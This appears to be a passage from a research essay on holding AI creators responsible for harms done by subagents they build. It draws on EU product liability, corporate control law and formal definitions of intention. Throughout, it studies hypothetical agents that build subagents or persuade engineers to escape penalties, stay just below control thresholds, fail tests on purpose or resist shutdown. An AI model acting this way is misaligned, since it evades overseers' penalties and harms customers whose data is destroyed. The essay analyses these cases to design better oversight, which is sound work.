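The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that enter the market or commercial use after 9 December 2026. A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer does any of the following:

- adds a component or modifies the product
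- authorizes or consents to someone else doing so
- has the ability to supply software updates, directly or through someone else.

Any one of these conditions is enough, whereas IFRS 10 requires all of its conditions to be met. The ability to update a product counts as control even if the manufacturer never uses it. A developer that hosts an AI model and can change it at any time therefore remains in control.

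Control matters because manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose that defence if the defect came from updates or machine-learning algorithms within their control.

A manufacturer that gave up the ability to send updates, much as the creator in the grid gives up command, would still be liable for defects that existed at release. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers also stay responsible when a product causes harm by behaving in ways nobody expected, if they built it to be capable of developing such behaviour. The directive therefore covers both run-time and design-time control.

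The directive would not fully solve the cloud case. Only a person or a legal entity such as a company can be a manufacturer, so the first system can't be one. It is also unclear whether its subagents would count as components the developer had authorized, because making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. If the deleted accounts were business records, the customer would have to rely on other law.

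| Test | Does unused power count? | Does design count? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality test | No, under *Garrett* | Sometimes, as in *Glenn* |
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes | No, if the subagent ignores orders |
| IFRS 10 | Yes | Not by itself |
| EU product liability | Yes | Yes |

### Chains of control

A creator can also act through a subagent that launches or directs others. Company law has the same problem with chains of shareholdings, and computer scientists have a standard rule for it. As *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) states it, a person or company controls another company if it owns more than 50% of it, counting its own shares and those of every company it already controls. Write $s_{yz}$ for the fraction of company $z$ that $y$ owns. Then $x$ controls $z$ if

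$$s_{xz} + \sum_{y \,:\, x \text{ controls } y} s_{yz} > 0.5.$$

Suppose A holds 60% of B and 30% of C, and B holds 25% of C. A controls B, so it decides how B votes. That gives A 55% of the votes in C, and A therefore controls C as well. Its economic stake in C is smaller, because A is entitled to only 60% of what B earns:

$$0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.25 = 0.45.$$

*De Facto Control* (2017), a study of how the law determines a company's nationality, criticizes a rule that multiplies stakes to measure voting control. If A holds 60% of B and B holds 30% of C, the rule gives A 18% of the votes in C. But A wins every vote in B, so it decides how B casts the full 30%. The difference grows with the length of the chain. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, and so on through ten companies, controls the last one with an economic stake of about 0.12%. Control passes down a chain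 of subagents in the same way, so adding links doesn't dilute the creator's control.

The rule is recursive, because working out what A controls requires knowing what else A controls. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020) explains that the solution is the least fixed point, the smallest set of control relations that satisfies the rule. A program starts with direct majority holdings, adds the control relations they imply, and repeats until nothing changes.

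Choosing the smallest set matters when companies own each other. Suppose B and C each own 60% of the other, and A owns 10% of each. If A controlled C, it would have 70% of the votes in B, and if it controlled B, it would have 70% of the votes in C. These two conclusions support only each other. The program starts with A's 10% in each company, which is too little to derive control of either one.

### What takes the place of shares

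Several things let someone direct or stop a subagent, and each roughly corresponds to a sign of power in IFRS 10, although AI systems don't have shareholders.

| Means of control | What its holder can do | Counterpart in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and instructions | Change how the subagent makes decisions | Appointing the managers |
| Credentials | Decide which machines and data it can reach | Owning a licence the business needs |
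| Compute | Decide whether it can keep running | Funding the business |
| Power to stop it | End its work | Removing the managers |

Some kinds of evidence for control are weaker than others. Under IFRS 10, a company's economic dependence on an investor does not by itself give the investor power over it. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider wouldn't control a subagent just because the subagent runs on its machines. The power to stop a subagent is also only a veto, since whoever holds it can prevent the subagent from deleting something but can't make it do so.

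These means of control can't be added up like shares. If a deletion requires both a credential and an approval code, someone with only one of them doesn't have half the control. The recursive rule still works if the designer replaces the 50% threshold with a list of combinations that are enough to direct the subagent. The creator controls the subagent if it and the subagents it already controls together hold one of those combinations.

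Suppose the first system holds the credential and builds an approver subagent that holds the code and always follows the first system's orders. The first system controls the approver, so it also controls the deletion. Adding a subagent whose only job is to type "approved" reduces the creator's share of responsibility under the Shapley value, but it makes no difference under the control test.

### When control is a matter of degree

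A majority threshold is simple, but it gives opposite results for holdings of 49.9% and 50.1%. *Economic relativity* (2025), a paper on valuing networks of companies, criticizes this jump and describes graded alternatives. One gives each shareholder a weight equal to its squared share divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares:

$$\frac{s_i^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}.$$

This formula reflects how widely the other shares are spread. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) identifies this as important because even a small shareholder can have a lot of control if the others are dispersed. In one IFRS 10 example, an investor has 48% of the votes and thousands of others have at most 1% each. The investor's weight is at least about 0.98, and IFRS 10 concludes that it has power. In another example, one investor has 45%, two have 26% each, and three have 1% each. The largest investor's weight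 is only 0.60, and IFRS 10 concludes that it does not have power.

The formula fails on a third example. An investor holds 35% of the votes, three others hold 5% each, and the rest are widely dispersed. The formula gives the investor a weight above 0.9. But holders of 75% of the votes have taken part in recent meetings, so the investor needs more than 37.5% to win, and under IFRS 10 it lacks power. The formula counts shares but ignores how the other shareholders behave. Counting credentials and compute could mislead in the same way, so measuring how the subagent responds is better.

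Randomness also makes those responses a matter of degree. A creator can have substantial control over the total harm even with almost no control over any one decision. Suppose the creator can choose between a program that wrongly deletes a machine in 2% of its decisions and one that does so in 5%. The creator's design-time control over a single decision is 0.03. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least four wrongful deletions is 14% with the first program and 74% with the second, so the creator's control over that outcome is 0.60.

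A subagent's learning after launch can reduce its creator's run-time control. If the subagent obeys a stop command 99% of the time at first but only 60% after a month of learning, and never stops without one, the creator's run-time control falls from 0.99 to 0.60. An investigator should therefore measure run-time control as it was when the harm occurred. Potential design-time control doesn't fall if the creator could have installed a predictable program instead. Judging creators by potential design-time control therefore gives them no reason to build unpredictable subagents, whereas reducing blame for effects that nobody could foresee does.

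Design-time control is close to 1 for almost anything a creator builds from scratch, because the creator could have programmed it to do harm. This is true even of the harmless invoice reader in the cloud case, which could have been programmed to delete machines. A high score alone therefore isn't enough to establish responsibility, but a score of 0 at both creation and run time is a good reason to clear a supposed creator.

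A measured score of 0 is weaker evidence than a positive score, because an investigator can try only some of the possible commands. The largest difference found is therefore a lower bound on the creator's control. Even if a thousand test commands have no effect, the subagent may still obey a password that only the creator knows.

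## A formal test of purpose, and both tests applied to cases

Control alone can't distinguish harmful subagents from harmless ones, so an attribution rule may also need to consider the creator's purpose, as courts usually do. That requires a definition of purpose that an investigator can apply without reading the creator's mind.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses a definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The last condition is the hardest to check. Some computer scientists instead ask what the agent would have done if the outcome had been certain to happen regardless of its action.

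### Taking away the reason

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume an agent that maximizes its expected utility $u$. The investigator compares the action it chose, $a$, with the alternatives in a reference set $R$. Let $Y$ be a set of outcomes, and let $Y_a$ mean that those outcomes turn out as they would have under $a$, whatever the agent does. The agent intends to affect the outcomes in $Y$ if

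$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in R} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a';\, Y_a)\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes makes this true. In words, once the outcomes in $Y$ are settled, some alternative is at least as good as $a$, so the agent has lost its reason for choosing $a$.

In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and going to jail at -200. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of going to jail, planting the bomb is worth 80 to him, and staying at home is worth 0. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 100, more than planting the bomb, so Louis intends Rufus's death. If Sibella, but not Rufus, were certain to die anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend hers.

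Now suppose Louis wants both of them dead and values each death at 50. If one death were certain whatever he did, staying at home would be worth only 50, and he would still plant the bomb. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were certain. The definition uses sets of outcomes to handle such cases, and it correctly classifies both deaths as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then define the particular outcome an agent intends as the best one it considers possible. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this can give the wrong answer. They describe a video app whose recommendation algorithm earns a reward when the user watches, and which can keep the user watching by showing addictive videos. The algorithm gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, although it can't make the user fall asleep. Under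 the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep but doesn't intend the watching that its addictive videos cause.

Ward and colleagues correct this by fixing outcomes only in particular circumstances and requiring the set of circumstances to be as small as possible. The algorithm's actions make no difference while the user is asleep, so the smallest set excludes that circumstance. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome under their definition, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

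The definition also covers the steps an agent needs to reach its goal. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. The definition excludes side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

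The law often also treats an almost certain side effect as intended, such as the passengers' deaths when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. An attribution rule for AI needs to do the same. Otherwise, a creator that knew its subagent would destroy the customer's accounts, and didn't care, would count as having no wrongful purpose.

The result can also depend on how the investigator describes the events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that an agent diverts onto a loop of track, where it hits one person and stops before reaching five others. The agent intends the collision but not the person's death if the two are separate variables, and intends both if one variable covers them. Similarly, a creator that deletes a machine to save rent intends the deletion, but it intends to destroy the accounts on the machine only if one variable covers both events.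 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine one event without the other, so the investigator would need to know what the creator understood about the machine.

### A test for evasion

A creator may wish nobody harm but still build a subagent to escape a penalty. The definition of intention suggests the test below for detecting this, but the test is not an established result.

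A subagent is evasive if building it is the creator's best plan when the penalty ignores the subagent's effects, but not when the penalty includes them or when there is no penalty. "Best" means strictly better than every other plan.

Suppose pressing a button earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per turn. The creator can walk directly to the button in 8 turns, but this causes damage, which carries a penalty of 0.5. It can take a harmless detour of 20 turns. Or it can build a subagent that takes the direct route and causes the same damage, for a total of 12 turns.

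| Plan | No penalty | Penalty ignores the subagent | Penalty includes the subagent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk directly | **0.43** | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Take the detour | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.12** |
| Build the subagent | 0.28 | **0.28** | −0.22 |

The creator walks directly if there is no penalty, builds the subagent if the penalty excludes the subagent's effects, and takes the detour if the penalty includes them. The subagent is therefore evasive. The result is the same for any penalty above about 0.15.

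The comparison with no penalty follows from the definition of intention. Without a penalty, walking directly would be worth 0.43 to the creator, so it would have no reason to build something worth 0.28. Avoiding the penalty is therefore one of the outcomes the creator intends.

Comparing with a penalty that includes the subagent's effects protects creators that build subagents to do less damage. Suppose the subagent is small and careful, and its damage adds only 0.1 to the penalty. Building it is worth 0.18 even when its effects count, which is more than the detour is worth. The creator still builds the subagent because of the penalty, since with no penalty it would walk directly, but the penalty has worked as the designer wanted.

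*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) proposed a related check called intent verification, which penalizes any step that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. If the subagent above takes four turns to build and eight to walk, all four building steps fail this check, because none of them lets the creator reach the button any sooner. But building the careful subagent also fails for the same reason, and so does a step onto the detour that leads away from the direct route. Turner acknowledged that the check might be too strict, but preferred that to a check that was too lax.

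The evasion test also has a gap, because a creator can pass it and still avoid a penalty. Suppose the creator finds a way to get the subagent to the button in 7 turns, one fewer than before, with the same damage. Building the subagent is now worth 0.48, so it would be the best plan even without a penalty, and the creator passes the test. But a penalty that included the subagent would reduce this value by 0.5 to −0.02, and the creator would take the detour instead.

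The formal definition of intention gives no clear answer here, because the result depends on which alternatives the reference set includes. If the only alternative to building is walking directly, the creator intends both to arrive early and to avoid the penalty, since guaranteeing just one of these outcomes would not make walking as good as building. If the set also includes the detour, guaranteeing early arrival is enough to remove the reason for building, so avoiding the penalty is not intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

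A designer who can calculate the last column of the table doesn't need this test during training, because penalizing the creator for the subagent's effects is simpler. The test is more useful when a penalty has already missed something and an investigator wants to know why the creator built the subagent. The investigator can also apply it to other ways of escaping a penalty, such as the restrictions an agent places on its own future actions in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

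### Four rules and six cases

The tests of control and purpose can be combined into different attribution rules. Four of them cover most of the approaches that designers and courts have taken:

- The **descendant rule** charges a creator for every harm that would not have happened without it.
- The **control rule** charges it for every harm over which it had control of at least 0.5, either at creation or at run time.
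- The **purpose rule** requires that much control and also that the creator caused the harm and had a wrongful purpose. The purpose is wrongful if the creator intended the harm, was almost certain of it, or was evading a penalty.
- The **pooling rule** groups all the agents that are running under common control on the same task, and charges each of them for what any of them does.

The purpose rule resembles the instrumentality test for veil piercing, and the pooling rule resembles enterprise liability.

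The hard-wired robot, which takes no orders, is the evasive subagent from the worked example. In the boulder case, the creator gets the same result in the same time by rolling a boulder down the direct route. The obedient subagent is the fourth system in the cloud case. Its creator wanted only a lower bill and saw a 2% risk to the customer's data.

In the sibling case, a creator launches two subagents to remove idle machines. One destroys the customer's accounts, and the question is whether the other should be held responsible. In the successor case, a subagent keeps deleting machines because someone switched off its creator and forgot about the subagent. Its creator also wanted only a lower bill. In the last case, a creator that isn't allowed to delete customer data persuades an engineer to do it. The most persuasive message it could send raises the chance that the engineer deletes the data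 from 5% to 45%, so the creator's control is 0.40.

| Case | Descendant rule | Control rule | Purpose rule | Pooling rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired robot | Charge | Charge | Charge | Charge |
| Boulder | Charge | Charge | Charge | No charge |
| Obedient subagent | Charge | Charge | No charge | Charge |
| Sibling subagents | No charge | No charge | No charge | Charge |
| Successor | Charge | Charge | No charge | No charge |
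| Persuaded human | Charge | No charge | No charge | No charge |

All four rules attribute the hard-wired robot's effects to its creator, but only because the control measure includes design-time control. If it included only run-time control, only the descendant rule would attribute those effects to the creator.

The pooling rule doesn't cover the boulder because a boulder isn't an agent, so it can't belong to a group of agents. A creator under this rule would have a reason to use boulders and scripts instead of subagents. The designer can fix this by treating whatever a creator does with an object as the creator's own act.

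In the case of the obedient subagent, the creator was at most careless, so the purpose rule clears it, as would the evasion principle in *Prest*. That may be right for someone deciding whether the creator deserves blame. It is less useful for a designer who wants the creator to check for backups next time, because a creator that is never penalized for carelessness has no reason to become more careful.

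Only the pooling rule counts one sibling's deletion against the other, which neither caused nor controlled it. A designer who wants to pool could add up the harm across the group but count the total only against the creator.

The successor case also raises a practical problem, because a creator that has stopped no longer receives rewards from which to subtract a penalty. A designer using the descendant or control rule would have to penalize the creator at launch, based on a forecast. If the successor will do damage of 0.1 per turn from turn 20 onwards, the discounted total at launch is $0.9^{20} \times 0.1 \times 10$, or about 0.12. This works only if the forecast includes the possibility that nobody will switch the successor off. The pooling rule doesn't penalize the creator, because the creator was no longer running when the harm occurred.

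Only the descendant rule charges the creator that persuaded the engineer, but it also makes the creator clingy by charging it for choices that people make freely. The purpose rule misses the persuader because the creator's control was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.5, even though its purpose was clearly wrongful. A designer could set a lower threshold for the purpose rule than for the control rule, because the purpose requirement already protects innocent creators. With a threshold of 0.1, the purpose rule would charge the persuader and still clear the creator of the obedient subagent.

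### Staying just below the threshold

Wherever the designer sets a threshold, a creator can look for a plan that stays just below it. Suppose the creator in the last case approaches two engineers separately. Its control over what each engineer does is still 0.40, but the chance that at least one deletes the data rises from about 10% to about 70%, so its control over whether the data survives is 0.60. An investigator can close this gap by measuring control over the loss instead of over each engineer, but another creator may find a gap that nobody has thought of.

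This is the usual defence of open-ended legal standards. In *Equity as Meta-Law*, Smith (2021) describes opportunism as taking unforeseen advantage of a rule that normally works. Smith argues that the law handles it best with two layers. Ordinary rules stay simple and general, and a second layer, which grew out of the English courts of equity, allows closer scrutiny when there are signs of trouble such as bad faith. For example, a creditor might accept payment of a debt and promise not to sue, then sue anyway because the debtor never had the debt formally cancelled. The ordinary rules favoured the creditor, but a court of equity would stop the creditor from relying on them.

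Modern corporate law uses the same approach. *The Equity in Corporate Law* quotes the principle from *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, in *A Safety Valve Model of Equity as Anti-opportunism*, support the two-layer arrangement with a formal model of contracting. In their model, simple, imperfect rules achieve the best possible result as long as nobody is an opportunist, and equity helps when some people are.

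The old objection to equity is that it depends on the judge. The English lawyer John Selden complained in the seventeenth century that equity varied with the Chancellor's conscience, as if the standard foot were the length of each Chancellor's own foot. Macey and Mitts blame needless litigation over veil piercing on the lack of a "workable algorithm". Clear rules would discourage creditors with weak claims from suing and encourage defendants with weak defences to settle.

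Training an AI system adds two more difficulties. A penalty has to be a number, and the system may need one at every step, which is too often for careful review. The system may also face the same reviewer thousands of times and so learn what the reviewer lets through.

The designer could still use two layers, applying a simple rule at every step and reserving the review for cases with a warning sign, such as a subagent that ignores its creator's orders. The evasion test could provide another warning sign, because its result depends on why the creator chose a plan, not on how close the plan comes to a threshold. If the creator approaches two engineers only because the rule doesn't penalize it, that plan stops being the best one as soon as the rule does.

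For this purpose, the designer can leave out the no-penalty comparison and ask only whether counting the subagent's effects would have changed the creator's plan. This simpler test would also catch the subagent that reaches the button in 7 turns. It would catch some innocent creators too, but they would face only a review.

### Reading purpose from a trained system

It may be impossible to tell what a trained system was trying to do. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), researchers still don't agree on a formal definition of intention, and one well-known textbook calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people can usually guess what motivates an animal, such as food or escape, but are much less sure what drives a language model, if anything does.

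Ward and colleagues infer a system's intentions from its behaviour by making an outcome certain and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. Another agent, trained with the coin in many different places, changed its route when the coin moved.

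Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test gives the same results as their definition of intention, but only for a system that acts optimally under every change the investigator might make and changes its behaviour only to gain something. Real systems may not meet these conditions. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when the researchers asked it to, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made GPT-4 recognize what the instructions were for or give more weight to avoiding harm.

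*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) identifies two further problems with judging goals by behaviour. A system may have a goal but fail to pursue it because it lacks the ability. A system with bad goals may also behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves its purposes. Either problem could affect the evasion test. For example, a creator that suspects a test might build no subagents until the test is over. The study recommends examining the system's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

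Some systems have no beliefs about the penalty. An agent that learns purely by trial and error might build subagents only because doing so raised its score in training. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that such an agent could still meet Duff's definition, because training makes it more likely to choose whatever brings about the rewarded outcome. It concedes that calling this a belief may be a stretch.

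An investigator could avoid the question by applying the evasion test to the training process. The investigator would train three copies of the creator: one with no penalty, one with a penalty that ignores subagents, and one with a penalty that covers them. If only the second copy learns to build subagents, the training setup has produced evasion, whatever the creator believes. The method is expensive for a large model, and random differences between training runs could mislead an investigator who trained only one copy of each kind.

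The subagent's design may also reveal why the creator built it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, treating an outcome as intentional if the architecture was chosen in order to cause it. One of the programs in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* begins, "Do nothing until you see that A is not optimising reward R". That instruction doesn't help the subagent reach the blue button, and its only use is to keep the penalty from rising. A subagent that was trained rather than programmed would have no such line to inspect.

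### Presumptions that the creator must rebut

When purpose is hard to prove, the law sometimes presumes a fact and requires the other side to disprove it. Akzo Nobel, for instance, had to show that its wholly owned subsidiaries decided their own conduct. An attribution rule could presume that a creator was evading a penalty if its subagent's effects escaped the penalty and the subagent ignored the creator's orders. The creator's developer, who has the records and can run the system again, could rebut this by showing that the creator would have built the same subagent if there had been no penalty, or if the penalty had also covered the subagent's effects.

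Suppose 1,000 creators build subagents that ignore orders, and 100 of them do it to evade a penalty. A behavioural test catches 80% of the evaders and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore flags 80 evaders and 90 innocent creators, so 53% of its flags are wrong. Now suppose developers can rebut the presumption for 80% of the flagged innocent creators, and dishonestly rebut it for 10% of the flagged evaders. That leaves 72 evaders and 18 innocent creators, so 20% of the remaining flags are wrong.

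These rates are invented, and the benefit depends on how easily innocent creators can prove their case. If developers kept no records and couldn't afford to run the system again, most of the 90 innocent creators would remain charged. A designer who accepts proof that a creator would have built the subagent with no penalty also clears the creator that reaches the button in 7 turns. A stricter designer could accept only proof that the creator would have built the subagent with its effects included.

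### When the charge is too large

A rule that counts too much can stop creators from doing useful work. Suppose the first system in the cloud case can save the firm $3,000 by launching the subagent that deletes idle machines. The launch has a 2% chance of destroying data worth $50,000, so the expected loss is $1,000 and the launch is worthwhile. But the cloud provider loses the $3,000 in revenue that the firm saves. The descendant rule counts that loss as a harm too, which raises the expected charge to $4,000, more than the saving, so the creator doesn't launch the subagent.

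This doesn't discourage delegation specifically, because the creator would be penalized equally for the provider's lost revenue if it deleted the machines itself. The problem is that the list of harms includes losses nobody has a right to be protected from, such as revenue lost when a customer decides to rent less. A designer can leave these losses out and use the same list whether the creator acts directly or through a subagent.

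The pooling rule can overcharge even with a sensible list. If it charges the creator and each of its four subagents for the same $1,000 expected loss, and the designer trains them on the sum of their rewards, the total charge is $5,000. The launch is then no longer worthwhile, and the group would spend up to $5,000 to avoid a $1,000 loss. Charging the group only once for the loss avoids this.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest another way to limit the charge, which is to reduce an agent's blame when the alternative would have cost it more. If an action makes a harm more likely by $\delta$ than the alternative would, and the alternative costs $c$ more, the agent's blame relative to that alternative is

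$$\delta \cdot \frac{N - c}{N},$$

where $N$ is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. Suppose that checking for backups would have cost $200 and removed the 2% risk. With $N$ at $1,000, the creator's blame for not checking is 0.016 instead of 0.02. A larger $N$ gives less weight to the cost, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the choice is somewhat subjective. A creator could also lower its blame by making the alternative expensive, for example by giving up its permission to read the backup records. The designer would therefore need to measure the cost as it was before the creator changed it.

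Another option is to presume evasion only when the creator can't redirect or stop the subagent. Most useful delegation would then be exempt, and creators would have a reason to keep control of their subagents, whereas penalties on gaining power encourage them to give it up. But a creator could qualify for the exemption with a stop command that works too slowly to prevent the harm, so the exemption should require commands that take effect in time.
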